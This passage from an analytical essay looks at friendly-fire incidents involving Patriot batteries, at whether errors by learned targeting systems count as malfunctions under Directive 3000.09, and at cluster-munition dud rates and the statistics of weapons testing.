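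The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British board of inquiry, explains why a Patriot crew fired on the aircraft. The Tornado had just begun its descent and was at almost 18,000 feet. Its flight path met the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and it did not answer an identification friend or foe (IFF) query. A symbol on the crew's screen showed such a missile coming straight at them, and they had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

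The Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. But the computer applied the criteria it had, so on this account the Patriot did not malfunction in the strict sense, although the Tornado did. The board concluded that the aircraft's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit, and that a Mode IV reply would have prevented the launch of the missile that hit it.

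The board listed eight contributory factors. Some of the Patriot crew's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and knew little about other traffic in the area. Nobody had loaded the codes for Mode I, an unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used, although the codes would have made no difference if a power failure had disabled the Tornado's whole IFF set. The crew had learned in training to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

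The American and British governments emphasised different causes. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failure of the Tornado's IFF, concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, and reported no negligence. A British ministerial statement in Hansard (2004) also cited the IFF failure, but added the wide criteria and the weak rules of engagement. The Register (2004) quoted the minister's phrase "system error", which could cover all of these causes. The two inquiries had shared their evidence, and their accounts can both be true, but the American account drew attention to the British part of the problem.

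If the crew followed their training and orders, the question becomes whether the people who wrote the criteria, the rules of engagement and the training committed misconduct. The British summary does not name those people.

In April 2003 a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that was returning to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* identifies this as one of three friendly-fire incidents that the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, examined. The panel reported that two of the aircraft had been mislabelled, one as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. The aircraft labelled a ballistic missile must have been the F/A-18. In the third incident, according to Fox News, a Patriot mistakenly tracked an American fighter, which bombed a radar in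 response.

The panel's public summary does not explain why the software misidentified an F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and it notes that there was often too little data to establish exact causes. It is therefore unclear whether something in that battery broke or another overly broad rule worked as written. The summary reviews the system's performance and does not say whether anyone was disciplined.

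The panel was more certain about the general problems. The Mode IV identification system had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. A force that knows its identification equipment often fails has less excuse for treating an aircraft's failure to reply as a sign that it is hostile. The batteries also received little information from other radars. They operated in a "largely automatic" way, which suited a heavy missile attack but not airspace full of friendly aircraft.

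A crew that had learned to trust every alarm could shoot down friendly aircraft even if the Patriot software was almost always right, because friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriots engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. If the software had recognised every enemy missile and mistaken only one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would still have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been false. In practice there were some 60 Patriot units, and several could track the same aircraft, so the panel put the number of possible encounters in the millions.

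Putting a person between the software and the missile helps only if that person has an independent way of checking and time to use it. The panel wanted operators to have more control, and SpaceNews read its summary as a finding that Patriots had too much autonomy. But the crew of the Vincennes had plenty of control, and they rejected correct data in favour of a mistaken account of what was happening. The Patriot crew had about a minute and a poor view of the traffic, while the captain of the Sides had his own radar picture and was not fighting gunboats.

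Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, draws on his experience as an Army Ranger platoon leader to argue against leaving lethal decisions in ground combat to machines. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work in "structured airspace", where he thinks sensors can easily tell objects apart. These cases only partly support that view. Both aircraft were in structured airspace, with Flight 655 inside a marked civilian corridor and the Tornado following the published procedure for returning aircraft. Aegis measured the airliner's movements accurately, and a computer that relied on those measurements might not have fired. But the Patriot applied its rules to the friendly Tornado's movements and classified it as an enemy missile.

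### Lohatlha and Kuwait

An air-defence gun can also kill without misidentifying anything. In 2007 an Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers during an exercise at Lohatlha in South Africa. Some people blamed a mechanical failure and others the gun's software. If the software was at fault, the failure could have been a malfunction or a poor design, depending on whether the program did what its designers had specified. Either explanation could be true without the gun having mistaken soldiers for aircraft, and it would still be unclear whether the planners of the exercise had kept people far enough from the line of fire.

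On 2 March 2026, during the American war with Iran, three US Air Force F-15Es went down over Kuwait. U.S. Central Command announced in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot them down during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely.

The three US F-15Es may have been shot down by a Kuwaiti fighter rather than a missile battery on the ground, as the term "air defences" suggests. People familiar with the matter told Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* that they believed at least one Kuwaiti fighter was responsible. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* reported that a single jet might have fired three missiles while responding to Iranian drones. Air Data News said the visible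 damage, including missing tails, was consistent with a missile from behind, but noted that neither Kuwait nor the US had confirmed which weapon was used.

More than six months later, the public information still did not fully explain why the three jets were misidentified. Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, reported that the Congressional Research Service, which does research for the US Congress, had counted them as friendly-fire losses. If a fighter pilot fired the missiles, automated classification may have played no part, and investigators would need to know what the pilot saw and what the controllers said. If a ground battery fired them, the inquiry would be more like the Tornado one.

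On 4 December 2026 another American jet, an F-16, crashed near the Strait of Hormuz. In a preliminary assessment, Central Command attributed the crash to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (quoted in Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). The Pentagon's chief spokesman then announced that "Incorrect Targeting" would replace the term "friendly fire", according to Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*. While "friendly fire" describes only whose side the victims were on, the new term also suggests a cause, which could prejudge an investigation. It would be misleading if someone chose the right target and the missile went astray, and it doesn't specify whether a person or software chose the target.

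### Why investigators could find the faulty rule

The British board could describe the fault in the Patriot's classification in one sentence because people had written the criteria in terms others could understand. Investigators could compare the Tornado's flight path and missing IFF reply with the criteria, see why the aircraft met them, and consider whether tighter criteria would have excluded it. They could also find out why the criteria were so broad, since someone had chosen to cover missiles from around the world and not just Iraq's.

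This kind of tracing also requires a record of what the system measured. The Vincennes's tapes were detailed enough to show one operator pressing the same button more than 20 times, to no effect, because a colleague had not completed an earlier step. But analysts could not extract data from the ship's display system, so they never established what the captain and his closest advisers had called up on their consoles. The panel's complaint about missing data in the F/A-18 case suggests that even a written rule is of limited help if nobody knows exactly what the software was responding to.

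Finding the rule did not lead to punishment. The inquiries cleared the people who fired on the airliner and the Tornado, and the public summaries do not identify who wrote the Patriot's criteria. People could read those criteria, but nobody corrected them before the Tornado's crew died. Once investigators found the fault, however, engineers knew which criteria to tighten. Software that has learned its categories from examples may contain no such rule to find.

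## Is a learned targeting error a malfunction?

A learned targeting error is usually not a malfunction, at least in the strict sense of a departure from design. A learned targeting system recognises targets by patterns fitted to training data rather than by hand-written rules. When it mistakes a water tank for a fuel tank, it has normally done the same calculation as when it gets the answer right. Often nothing in the weapon has broken, though somebody may have collected poor data, chosen the wrong kind of target or sent the weapon somewhere unfamiliar.

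### How the software learns

Every autonomous weapon needs a description of what it should attack. Boulanin and colleagues call this a target profile, and the weapon's software compares it with what the sensors pick up. For the Patriot, people wrote the profile as a set of criteria for an object's flight path. Nobody can write similar criteria for what a fuel tank looks like from every angle, in any light and half hidden by a tree, so engineers have software learn this from examples.

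Suppose a company wants to build a drone that attacks fuel tanks. Its engineers collect 20,000 aerial photographs and mark every fuel tank in them. They feed the photographs to a neural network, a program that turns the pixels showing an object into a score between 0 and 1. The score depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights, which start out random, so the first scores are useless.

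A training program then compares each score with the correct answer, which is 1 for a fuel tank and 0 for anything else, and calculates a penalty for the difference. For a real fuel tank, the penalty is often the negative natural logarithm of the score, so a score of 0.60 gives a penalty of 0.51 and a score of 0.95 gives a penalty of 0.05. The program works out which way to change each weight to lower the penalty, changes them all slightly and moves on to more photographs. After many rounds, most fuel tanks score close to 1 and most other objects close to 0.

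The engineers test the network on photographs kept back from training and choose a threshold, say 0.90. They typically also freeze the weights, so the drone learns nothing more after launch. In flight, the network scores the objects in the camera's view, and the drone attacks one that scores above the threshold.

The penalty depends only on the score and the correct answer, so training reinforces any pattern that separates fuel tanks from everything else in those photographs, even one that has nothing to do with fuel.

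### How a water tank scores as a fuel tank

A real network combines far too many patterns to list, but three are enough to show how the mistake happens. Suppose that the network responds to a white cylinder, to a fenced yard with pipes, and to a lorry parked alongside. It starts with a total of −4, then adds 3 for the cylinder, 2 for the yard and 2 for the lorry. It converts the total, z, into a score with the formula 1 / (1 + e^−z). With these invented numbers, the drone would treat four objects as follows:

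| Object | Total (z) | Score | Does the drone attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel tank in a fenced yard, with a lorry | 3 | 0.95 | Yes |
| Water tank in an open field | −1 | 0.27 | No |
| Water tank in a fenced yard | 1 | 0.73 | No |
| Water tank in a fenced yard, with a lorry | 3 | 0.95 | Yes |

The water tank in the yard is no longer safe once somebody parks a lorry next to it. The arithmetic is correct in all four rows, and a higher threshold would not help, because a drone that ignored the water tank at 0.95 would ignore the fuel tank too. A score of 0.95 also does not mean that the object is 95 per cent likely to be a fuel tank. In a district with many water tanks and few fuel tanks, most objects with that score could be water tanks.

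Nobody decided that a lorry should count for 2. In a real network, the lorry's effect on the score would be spread over many weights, and no line of the program would mention lorries. Investigators could still find this effect by experiment, for example by editing the lorry out of the picture and seeing the score fall to 0.73.

### Seven ways to hit the wrong tank

A drone might attack the water tank for quite different reasons, and "malfunction" fits only some of them.

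A cracked lens could blur the picture so that a bush beside the tank passes for a lorry. That is a malfunction in the strict sense, because an undamaged camera would have given the network a picture that scored 0.73. The factory or the maintenance crew could have found the crack. The designers could also have made the drone call off its attack whenever the picture was poor.

A programmer might type the threshold as 0.09 instead of 0.90, which would make even the water tank in the open field a target. A second programmer reading the code, or a simple test, should catch this. "Malfunction" fits here too, even though every drone with that software has the same fault, because the program does not do what its designers specified.

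"Malfunction" stops being the right word when the error comes from distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a system was trained on and those it meets in use. For example, a drone's training photographs might show low concrete water tanks, and the army then sends it to a region where the tanks are tall, white and made of steel. The engineers could have collected photographs from more places, the testers could have tried the drone in such a region, and the commander could have kept it where it was known to work. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires commanders to use autonomous weapons in a way consistent with their design and testing. An American commander who ignored that requirement might have committed misconduct, even though the drone worked exactly as built.

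The lorry is a misleading cue. It helped during training because lorries often stood beside fuel tanks and seldom beside water tanks. If the photographs the engineers kept back came from the same collection, they would not have exposed the problem, because the cue would have worked on them too. The cue fails once the drone reaches a place where lorries collect water, so a misleading cue and distribution shift often cause an error together. The drone has not malfunctioned, but its design is poor. The engineers had the best chance of preventing the error, by adding photographs of water tanks with lorries or by checking what raised the score.

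Sometimes the error is in the instruction rather than the software. A drone told to attack "storage tanks" will attack water tanks, and this is not a malfunction because the software is following its instruction. It might be misconduct, since the planner or whoever approved the plan could have chosen a narrower class of target.

An enemy might also paint a water tank and park an old lorry beside it so that drones waste their warheads there. A successful decoy doesn't make the drone malfunction, just as a wooden tank that fools a pilot doesn't mean the pilot has bad eyesight. The enemy is the main cause of the error, but not the only party that could have prevented it. Directive 3000.09 requires tests against adversaries who adapt and use realistic countermeasures.

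Finally, the software may have changed since the lawyers approved it. Suppose the network misses fuel tanks under camouflage nets, so the engineers retrain it with pictures of them. The new version finds more of these tanks, but it also raises the score of the water tank in the yard from 0.73 to 0.93. It works as its makers designed it, but it differs from the version the lawyers reviewed. Whoever released the update without a new review could have prevented the strike, and may have broken a rule by releasing it.

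The rule is not simple to apply. Under Directive 3000.09, a modified version of an approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, targets, operating environment or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" enough to fall outside the earlier approval. (Some defensive systems that an operator supervises are exempt, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when the military need is urgent.) Before such a weapon enters service, officials must also verify that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Engineers therefore have good reason to retrain a network quickly, and someone must then judge whether the new version substantially differs. Counting the changed weights would be little help, because retraining may alter nearly all of them with hardly any effect on what the drone attacks, and a small change may affect its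 targeting a great deal.

### What American policy calls a failure

Directive 3000.09 has a wider term, "failure", that covers nearly all of these cases. It defines a failure as an "actual or perceived degradation or loss of intended functionality", or an "inability of the system to perform as intended or designed". The causes it lists include malfunctions, human error, coding errors, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. Because it lists coding errors separately, it seems to use "malfunction" more narrowly than the strict sense, perhaps for hardware alone.

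A learned system can easily meet one of the two standards in "intended or designed" without meeting the other. The company intended its drone to attack fuel tanks, but it built a drone that attacks whatever scores above 0.90. When the drone attacks a water tank that scores 0.95, it performs as designed but not as intended. Conversely, a drone with the mistyped threshold might happen to meet a fuel tank first and destroy it, as intended, even though the program was not working as designed.

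Hand-written rules can also meet one standard and fail the other, as the Patriot's broad criteria did, but people wrote those rules and can read them. For a learned system, "the design" could mean the finished network with its frozen weights, in which case the drone can hardly ever depart from its design unless something damages it. It could also mean the goal the engineers were pursuing, in which case every wrong target is a departure and "malfunction" covers any result they did not want. A manufacturer facing a claim and a spokesperson facing reporters may prefer different readings, so anyone who hears "malfunction" should ask which design the speaker means.

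Directive 3000.09 defines an "unintended engagement" as any use of force against those whom commanders or operators "did not intend to be the targets", and includes unacceptable levels of collateral damage. The 2012 version, as quoted at the time by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), required force "resulting in damage" and referred to the intentions of "human operators". The 2023 version dropped the damage requirement and added commanders. Adding commanders helps when one person chose the target and another launched the drone.

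Intention is still awkward to apply when someone has chosen only a category of target. An operator who sends the drone after fuel tanks did not intend it to hit a water tank. But suppose it hits a fuel tank the operator had never heard of, one that supplies a hospital's generator. Whether that strike was unintended depends on how precisely one describes what the operator wanted, and the definition does not settle that. If the operator knew about the hospital and did not care, the strike was an intended engagement and possibly a crime, and the safeguards against unintended engagements are irrelevant.

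These definitions may be out of date. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that on 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, but no revised text appears to have been made public by early December. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued in July that the update should tighten the definitions, because people routinely confuse the different classes of autonomous weapon.

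The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) contains two definitions that bear on learned targeting. It defines reliability as a system's ability to perform as required, without failure, "under given conditions", and robustness as its ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, including "outside intended operating conditions". The fuel-tank drone could be very reliable in the region where the engineers took their photographs but not at all robust elsewhere. After it struck a water tank, its manufacturer could truthfully call it reliable, but the families would be right to consider that irrelevant.

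### Would an identical drone have done the same?

One way to separate many of these causes is to ask whether an identical, undamaged drone in the same place, with the same software and instructions, would have attacked the same object. This is only a suggested way to sort evidence, not a rule of law or a test from Directive 3000.09.

If the answer is no, something was wrong with that particular drone, such as the cracked lens, and "malfunction" probably fits. If the answer is yes, the cause is something all such drones share or the orders they received. Investigators should then look at the training data, the threshold, the choice of target and the approval of the latest version. The West German navy made a similar check on hardware when it tested its own Harpoons after the Danish misfire.

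Learned software is hard to explain but well suited to this kind of test. Engineers can copy a network exactly, unlike a motor, and run it on the same pictures thousands of times. They need the version the drone used, its settings and the pictures from the drone's camera. Without the pictures, they can stage the approach again, though different light or a missing lorry might change the result.

Sometimes the answer will be a proportion rather than a yes or no. If the water tank scored 0.90 on average, slight differences in angle or light would lead some identical drones to attack, say 60 out of 100, and the others to fly past. In that case, no one could tell from a single strike whether the drone had a defect.

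A coding fault can make every copy of a drone behave the same way, even though the program does not do what its designers specified. For example, every copy with the mistyped threshold would attack the water tank. Investigators who find that identical drones behave alike therefore also have to compare the code with the specification. They cannot make this comparison for the network's weights, because the weights have no such specification.

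It may also be unclear what counts as the identical unit. In a swarm, one drone may attack because of what another has detected, so testing a single drone could miss the cause. CSIS proposes treating the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. On that view, investigators would have to reproduce the entire sequence, including software that runs on the ground.

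Whether a learned targeting error is a malfunction affects what an armed force does with its other drones, even before anyone assigns blame. The force can repair or scrap one drone with a cracked lens. If the error comes from the network, every drone with the same software may attack the next water tank with a lorry beside it. A force that wrongly announces a malfunction, and believes it, will keep flying the others. Finding that the drones share an error does not settle who was at fault, however, since careful engineers may not have been able to foresee it.

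### The wall and the petrol station

The deaths in Zaporizhzhia require two separate answers, one about the choice of target and one about the flight.

If the investigators are right, an identical drone with the same instructions would have headed for the same petrol station and looked for propane tanks there. So the choice of target was not a malfunction, and reaching and destroying the tanks would not have made it one.

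The crash is harder to classify. If an identical drone would have cleared the building, a damaged part or a gust of wind may explain the crash. If it would have hit the same wall, the cause was probably the navigation software, its stored images or the route. If the other drones in the group had the same software, flew the same way and all cleared the building, that would suggest, though not prove, that something was wrong with the one that crashed.

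Katola (2026) notes in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* that the object-recognition code was still readable. If the recovered files are complete, engineers could run the recognition software on pictures of the petrol station and of water tanks. This would test the part of the system that was to choose the target, which may not be the part that failed to clear the building. To investigate the crash, they would need the navigation software, the stored terrain images and some record of height and wind.

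That article's headline conflates the two questions. According to the published account, the drone hit the wall before it reached the place where its software was to choose a target. A drone flying to fixed coordinates on the same route could have killed the same three people. The case is strong evidence that Russia has tested autonomous weapons near civilians, but weak evidence about learned targeting errors, because the deaths can be explained without one.

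### Does unpredictability change the law?

Some lawyers think learning makes no difference to the legal rules. A commander who launches a weapon has to take precautions and answer for the decision, whether the weapon contains a neural network or a clockwork fuse. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026), citing the legal scholar Michael Schmitt, summarizes the position as holding that operators who deploy a system remain responsible for whatever follows. Commanders have always used weapons they couldn't explain in detail and whose exact effects they couldn't predict. A commander who doesn't know how a drone will treat water tanks can keep it away from villages.

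Castellanos-Jankiewicz rejects this, arguing that learning systems adapt in real time and can behave in ways their designers did not foresee. Nobody can therefore fully predict or explain their choices in advance, although the law requires this. The article also argues that the legal assessment of each attack depends on a person's intention, but that the operators in Zaporizhzhia "selected a target category, not a victim".

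Parts of this argument go too far. The rules on precautions require attackers to do what is feasible, which is less than full prediction. A network with frozen weights does not adapt during an attack, and it gives the same picture the same score every time. People cannot predict its behavior because they cannot test it on every picture it might receive. Swarms whose members react to one another, and systems that keep learning, are harder to predict. Zaporizhzhia is a poor example because the operators' choice of a category did not cause the drone to hit the wall.

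But a learned error differs from the inaccuracy of older weapons. Gunners know from firing trials roughly how far their shells scatter, so they can aim at least that far from a school. A learned system's errors have no such radius. A drone might hit nothing but fuel tanks for weeks, then move to a new district and attack, with perfect aim, every water tank that has a lorry beside it. A commander cannot allow for that by leaving a wider margin, and a good record elsewhere is little reassurance. The commander needs to know what the network was trained on and where it has been tested, and the manufacturer may know this much better.

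Boulanin and colleagues take a position between the two. They conclude that using an autonomous weapon would most likely be unlawful under existing rules if nobody could sufficiently foresee its behaviour and effects. "Sufficiently" is hard to apply because the study leaves open how states should assess unpredictability before use, control it during an attack and examine it afterwards. The ICRC wants a clearer rule and, according to Castellanos-Jankiewicz, has called for an outright ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons.

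A disagreement about what the law of war is for underlies this. Boulanin and colleagues describe one view on which the law regulates effects, so armed forces may use any mix of people and machines as long as the results are lawful. On the other view, it also requires people to make certain judgements themselves. How often the drone hits water tanks, and whether a human crew would do better, matter on the first view. But even a drone that never hit a water tank could be unlawful on the second view if no person had judged whether the fuel tank it did hit was a military objective.

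## How much error is accepted, and can tests prove it?

If a weapon's errors come from its design rather than a fault in one copy, the force that buys it has to decide how many errors to accept. Armed forces have long done this with cluster munitions. They usually measure the dud rate, which is the share of submunitions that fail to explode as designed. Bombs that open over the wrong place, as may have happened at Niš, are a separate problem. Each dud is a malfunction, but a type of shell can meet its specification even if it leaves duds on every field it hits.

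### The American 1 per cent rule

In June 2008 the US Department of Defense decided that after 2018 its forces would use only cluster munitions that left less than 1 per cent of their submunitions unexploded. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2024), nobody could waive this rule. But on 30 November 2017 the deputy defense secretary signed a memo that delayed the ban on less reliable types indefinitely, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Embraces Cluster Munitions* (2017). Senior regional commanders may now use these types in extreme situations, and there is no deadline for replacing them. The department argued that it needed them against massed forces and had spent too little on replacements. Any new cluster munitions it buys must meet the 1 per cent standard or have "advanced features" that reduce the risk from duds.

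American export law still uses the same figure. Since late 2009 Congress has barred transfers of cluster munitions unless no more than 1 per cent of the submunitions remain unexploded "after arming", across the range of environments where armies are meant to use them. Requiring this across the whole range is strict, because one good result on a test range is not enough. But tests of an Israeli bomblet called the M85 suggest that the words "after arming" may make the law much weaker.

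### The M85 in tests and in Lebanon

An artillery shell carries 49 M85 bomblets. Each has a fuse that should fire on impact and a self-destruct device that should set it off if the fuse fails. Many armies that owned the M85 said fewer than 1 per cent failed, and British commanders who used it in Iraq in 2003 assumed a failure rate of 0.74 per cent.

King, Dullum and Østern (2007), in *M85*, examined sites in southern Lebanon where M85 bomblets fired by Israel in 2006 had landed. Israel had not released its firing data, so the researchers worked out the number of shells from the remains on the ground. At the three sites with enough evidence, the dud rates were 9.6, 11.5 and 12.2 per cent. These figures exclude shells that failed to open properly, which left another 43 duds at one site.

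The sites came from a list of places where clearance teams had already found duds, so the sample excludes shells that left none, and the true average may be lower. But this is unlikely to explain the whole gap. If each bomblet had a 1 per cent chance of failing, independently of the others, only about one shell in 7,500 would leave five or more duds, and five duds per shell is roughly a 10 per cent failure rate. Not all the researchers were campaigners. One was the chief scientist of Norway's defence research establishment, and the Norwegian army itself owned M85s.

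Norway had tested its own stock in 2006, on a flat range of sand and gravel. Of 9,408 bomblets, 104 failed, or 1.11 per cent. The failure rate was 0.92 per cent with the weaker firing charge and 1.47 per cent with the stronger one, because a faster shell spins faster and puts more stress on the bomblets. Israeli guns could use a still stronger charge. The hard ground also made the test easier, since nearly every impact fuse worked and the self-destruct device was seldom needed. According to Norwegian People's Aid, a mine-clearance charity that took part in the Lebanon study, only 35 of these devices were needed in the whole test, and one in four of them failed.

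The dud rate also depends on what testers count. Of Norway's 104 duds, 95 had never armed, meaning their fuses had not moved into the firing position. If testers count only the other nine, the "hazardous dud rate" is about 0.1 per cent, and some sources gave 0.06 per cent for the M85. But researchers put 93 of the unarmed duds into a cement mixer to imitate rough handling, and 18 exploded. If the American export law counts only submunitions that have armed, a shell could comply and still leave many duds that can kill.

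A low official failure rate can also make soldiers careless. King and colleagues cite Human Rights Watch's finding that the promise of few duds had "lulled" British forces in Iraq into using the M85 with less care.

### Shells for Ukraine

In July 2023 the United States agreed to send Ukraine cluster shells from its own stocks. The Pentagon said it had tested the shells five times between 1998 and 2020, and a spokesman said their failure rate in testing was under 2.35 per cent. But the Pentagon's own statements indicated that the shells contained older grenades known to fail at least 14 per cent of the time, according to the Oman Observer's *Cluster weapons U.S. is Sending Ukraine often fail to detonate* (2023).

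Press reports identified them as M864 shells, which carry 72 grenades, as Rosa Hernández (2023) notes in *U.S. Says Ukraine Gives Cluster Munitions Assurances*. An older American shell, the M483A1, carries 88. Human Rights Watch gives a failure rate of 3 to 14 per cent for its submunitions, and that was under test conditions. Multiplying the number of submunitions by the dud rate gives the expected number of duds:

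| Dud rate | Duds per shell with 88 submunitions | Duds per shell with 72 submunitions | Duds from 1,000 shells with 88 submunitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9 | 0.7 | 880 |
| 2.35% | 2.1 | 1.7 | 2,068 |
| 14% | 12.3 | 10.1 | 12,320 |

Even at a dud rate of 2.35 per cent, about 88 per cent of the larger shells would leave at least one dud, assuming that the submunitions fail independently. The 2.35 per cent rate comes from tests and the higher rate from use in the field, so both could have been reported honestly. Colin Kahl, the under secretary of defense, contrasted the 2.35 per cent with Russian dud rates of 30 to 40 per cent. If the Russian figure comes from battlefields, he was comparing test results with combat results.

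In 2025 Norwegian People's Aid republished the M85 study with a notice rejecting claims that any submunition could achieve a 1 per cent failure rate in combat. The organisation added that Israel fired so many submunitions of all types into southern Lebanon that even a 1 per cent failure rate would have left about 40,000 duds there.

The American government has meanwhile resumed buying these weapons. In September 2025 it gave an Israeli state-owned company a contract worth up to $829.1 million for a new cluster shell, the XM1208, according to Basmaci and Chappell's *Recommit to Restraint in U.S. Cluster Munitions Policy*. That December the US Army looked for American companies able to make 30,000 a year. In August 2026 the State Department told Congress about a planned delivery of nearly 50,000 American-made cluster munitions, according to Handicap International's *Streubomben Monitor 2026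 Major Findings* (2026). Pozniakovska's *Шкодять цивільним* (2026) reports that Human Rights Watch asked Congress to block a transfer of Turkish stocks to Ukraine because they were old and unreliable.

The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans these weapons, had 112 full members in September 2026. In March 2025, Lithuania became the first member to leave. Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, and 87 per cent of those whose status was known were civilians, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026).

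### Failure rates and design rules in treaties

One weapons treaty, the 1996 Amended Protocol II on mines and booby-traps, does set maximum failure rates for anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter. No more than 10 per cent of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. A back-up feature must also disable mines, so that no more than one activated mine in 1,000 still works after 120 days. If the two features fail independently and the first fails 10 per cent of the time, the second can fail no more than 1 per cent. As in the American export law, the limits apply only to "activated" mines, so mines that never armed are not counted.

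Before the 2008 convention, some governments wanted a similar limit for cluster munitions. King and colleagues objected that nobody could check compliance, because results depend on the ground, the charge and the age of the shells, and most manufacturers keep their test data secret. Germany had proposed a limit of 1 per cent for "dangerous" duds only. If one dud in ten is armed, as in Norway, that limit would have allowed a total dud rate of about 10 per cent.

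The negotiators chose design rules instead. A weapon with explosive submunitions is exempt from the ban only if it contains fewer than ten of them, each weighs more than four kilograms, and each can detect and engage a single target. Each must also have an electronic self-destruct mechanism and an electronic feature that deactivates it. An inspector can count and weigh submunitions without firing any. The XM1208 has nine submunitions, which meets the first condition, but a weapon must meet all five to be exempt.

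These rules deal with duds partly by requiring submunitions that find their own targets. The convention does not specify how often they must find the right target, and testing this would be hard. King and colleagues considered live trials of sensor-guided submunitions too expensive to give statistically sound results.

### How far may a weapon miss?

International judges have twice had to decide what a weapon's inaccuracy proved about the people who fired it. In May 1995 Milan Martić, the leader of a breakaway Serb republic in Croatia, ordered Orkan rockets with cluster warheads to be fired at Zagreb, killing seven people. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) heard that at maximum range an Orkan could miss by about a kilometre in any direction. In 2007 it held that the rocket, fired from so far away, could not hit specific targets in a city, and rejected the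 argument that Martić had aimed at military sites. The rockets' normal scatter was enough to make the attack unlawful, even without a malfunction.

The ICTY also tried Ante Gotovina, a Croatian general whose artillery shelled the town of Knin in August 1995. In 2011 the trial judges treated shells that landed within 200 metres of a military target as aimed at that target. They took the shells that landed farther away as evidence of an unlawful attack on the town, and sentenced Gotovina to 24 years in prison. In November 2012 the appeal judges all agreed that the trial judges had not derived the 200 metres from the evidence. They overturned the convictions by three votes to two, and did not set a different distance.

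Both trials concerned errors with a known physical cause and a rough size in metres. Even so, the judges in the second case could not agree on what the misses proved once the 200-metre limit no longer applied. Measuring the distance of a miss would not help identify a learned targeting error, because the weapon can choose the wrong target and hit it precisely.

Armed forces also have to allow for misses before they attack, but the American method for estimating collateral damage appears to leave out malfunctions. In the 2012 instruction that describes the method, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned that it does not predict the actual outcome of a strike, which can differ from the estimate partly because of the weapon's reliability. A commander who relies on the estimate alone has therefore not allowed for a bomb that falls short, as Israel said its munition did at Nuseirat.

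### What 299 correct decisions prove

Suppose an army will accept a drone only if it wrongly attacks fewer than 1 per cent of the civilian objects it examines. Testers show it civilian objects one at a time and count the mistakes. If the true error rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of no mistakes in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A drone with an error rate of exactly 1 per cent has a just over 5 per cent chance of making no mistakes in 298 trials, and a just under 5 per cent chance in 299.

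If the drone makes no mistakes in 299 trials, the testers can state with 95 per cent confidence that its error rate is below 1 per cent. This means that a drone with an error rate of 1 per cent or more would pass such a test less than 5 per cent of the time, not that there is a 95 per cent chance that the drone is good enough. To show a rate below 0.1 per cent with the same confidence, the testers need 2,995 trials without a mistake. King and colleagues give the same numbers for bomblets, and calculate that a single failure raises the number of trials needed to show a rate below 1 per cent from 299 to 473.

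Even a drone with a true error rate of 0.5 per cent, half the limit, would get through 299 trials without a mistake only about 22 per cent of the time. A bad drone can also pass by luck if the manufacturer keeps trying. Suppose engineers retrain the software after every failed test, but each new version still has an error rate of 1 per cent. After 14 versions, there is about an even chance that at least one has passed. The army should therefore ask how many versions failed before the one it is buying.

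Testing software is much cheaper than testing shells. Engineers can show a network a million pictures without clearing a field afterwards, so 2,995 trials are not hard to run. But they have no way of knowing what images the war will produce. Three hundred frames from one flight past one water tank amount to little more than a single trial, and even 2,995 varied pictures support a claim only about places like the ones where they were taken.

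If lorries stand beside one water tank in 1,000 in the test area, the drone that attacks a water tank only when a lorry is beside it has an error rate of 0.1 per cent there and a 74 per cent chance of passing the 299 trials. If the army then sends it to a district where lorries stand beside one tank in ten, it will attack 10 per cent of the tanks. The test's arithmetic was right, but its result is useless in the new district because the conditions have changed, a problem known as distribution shift.

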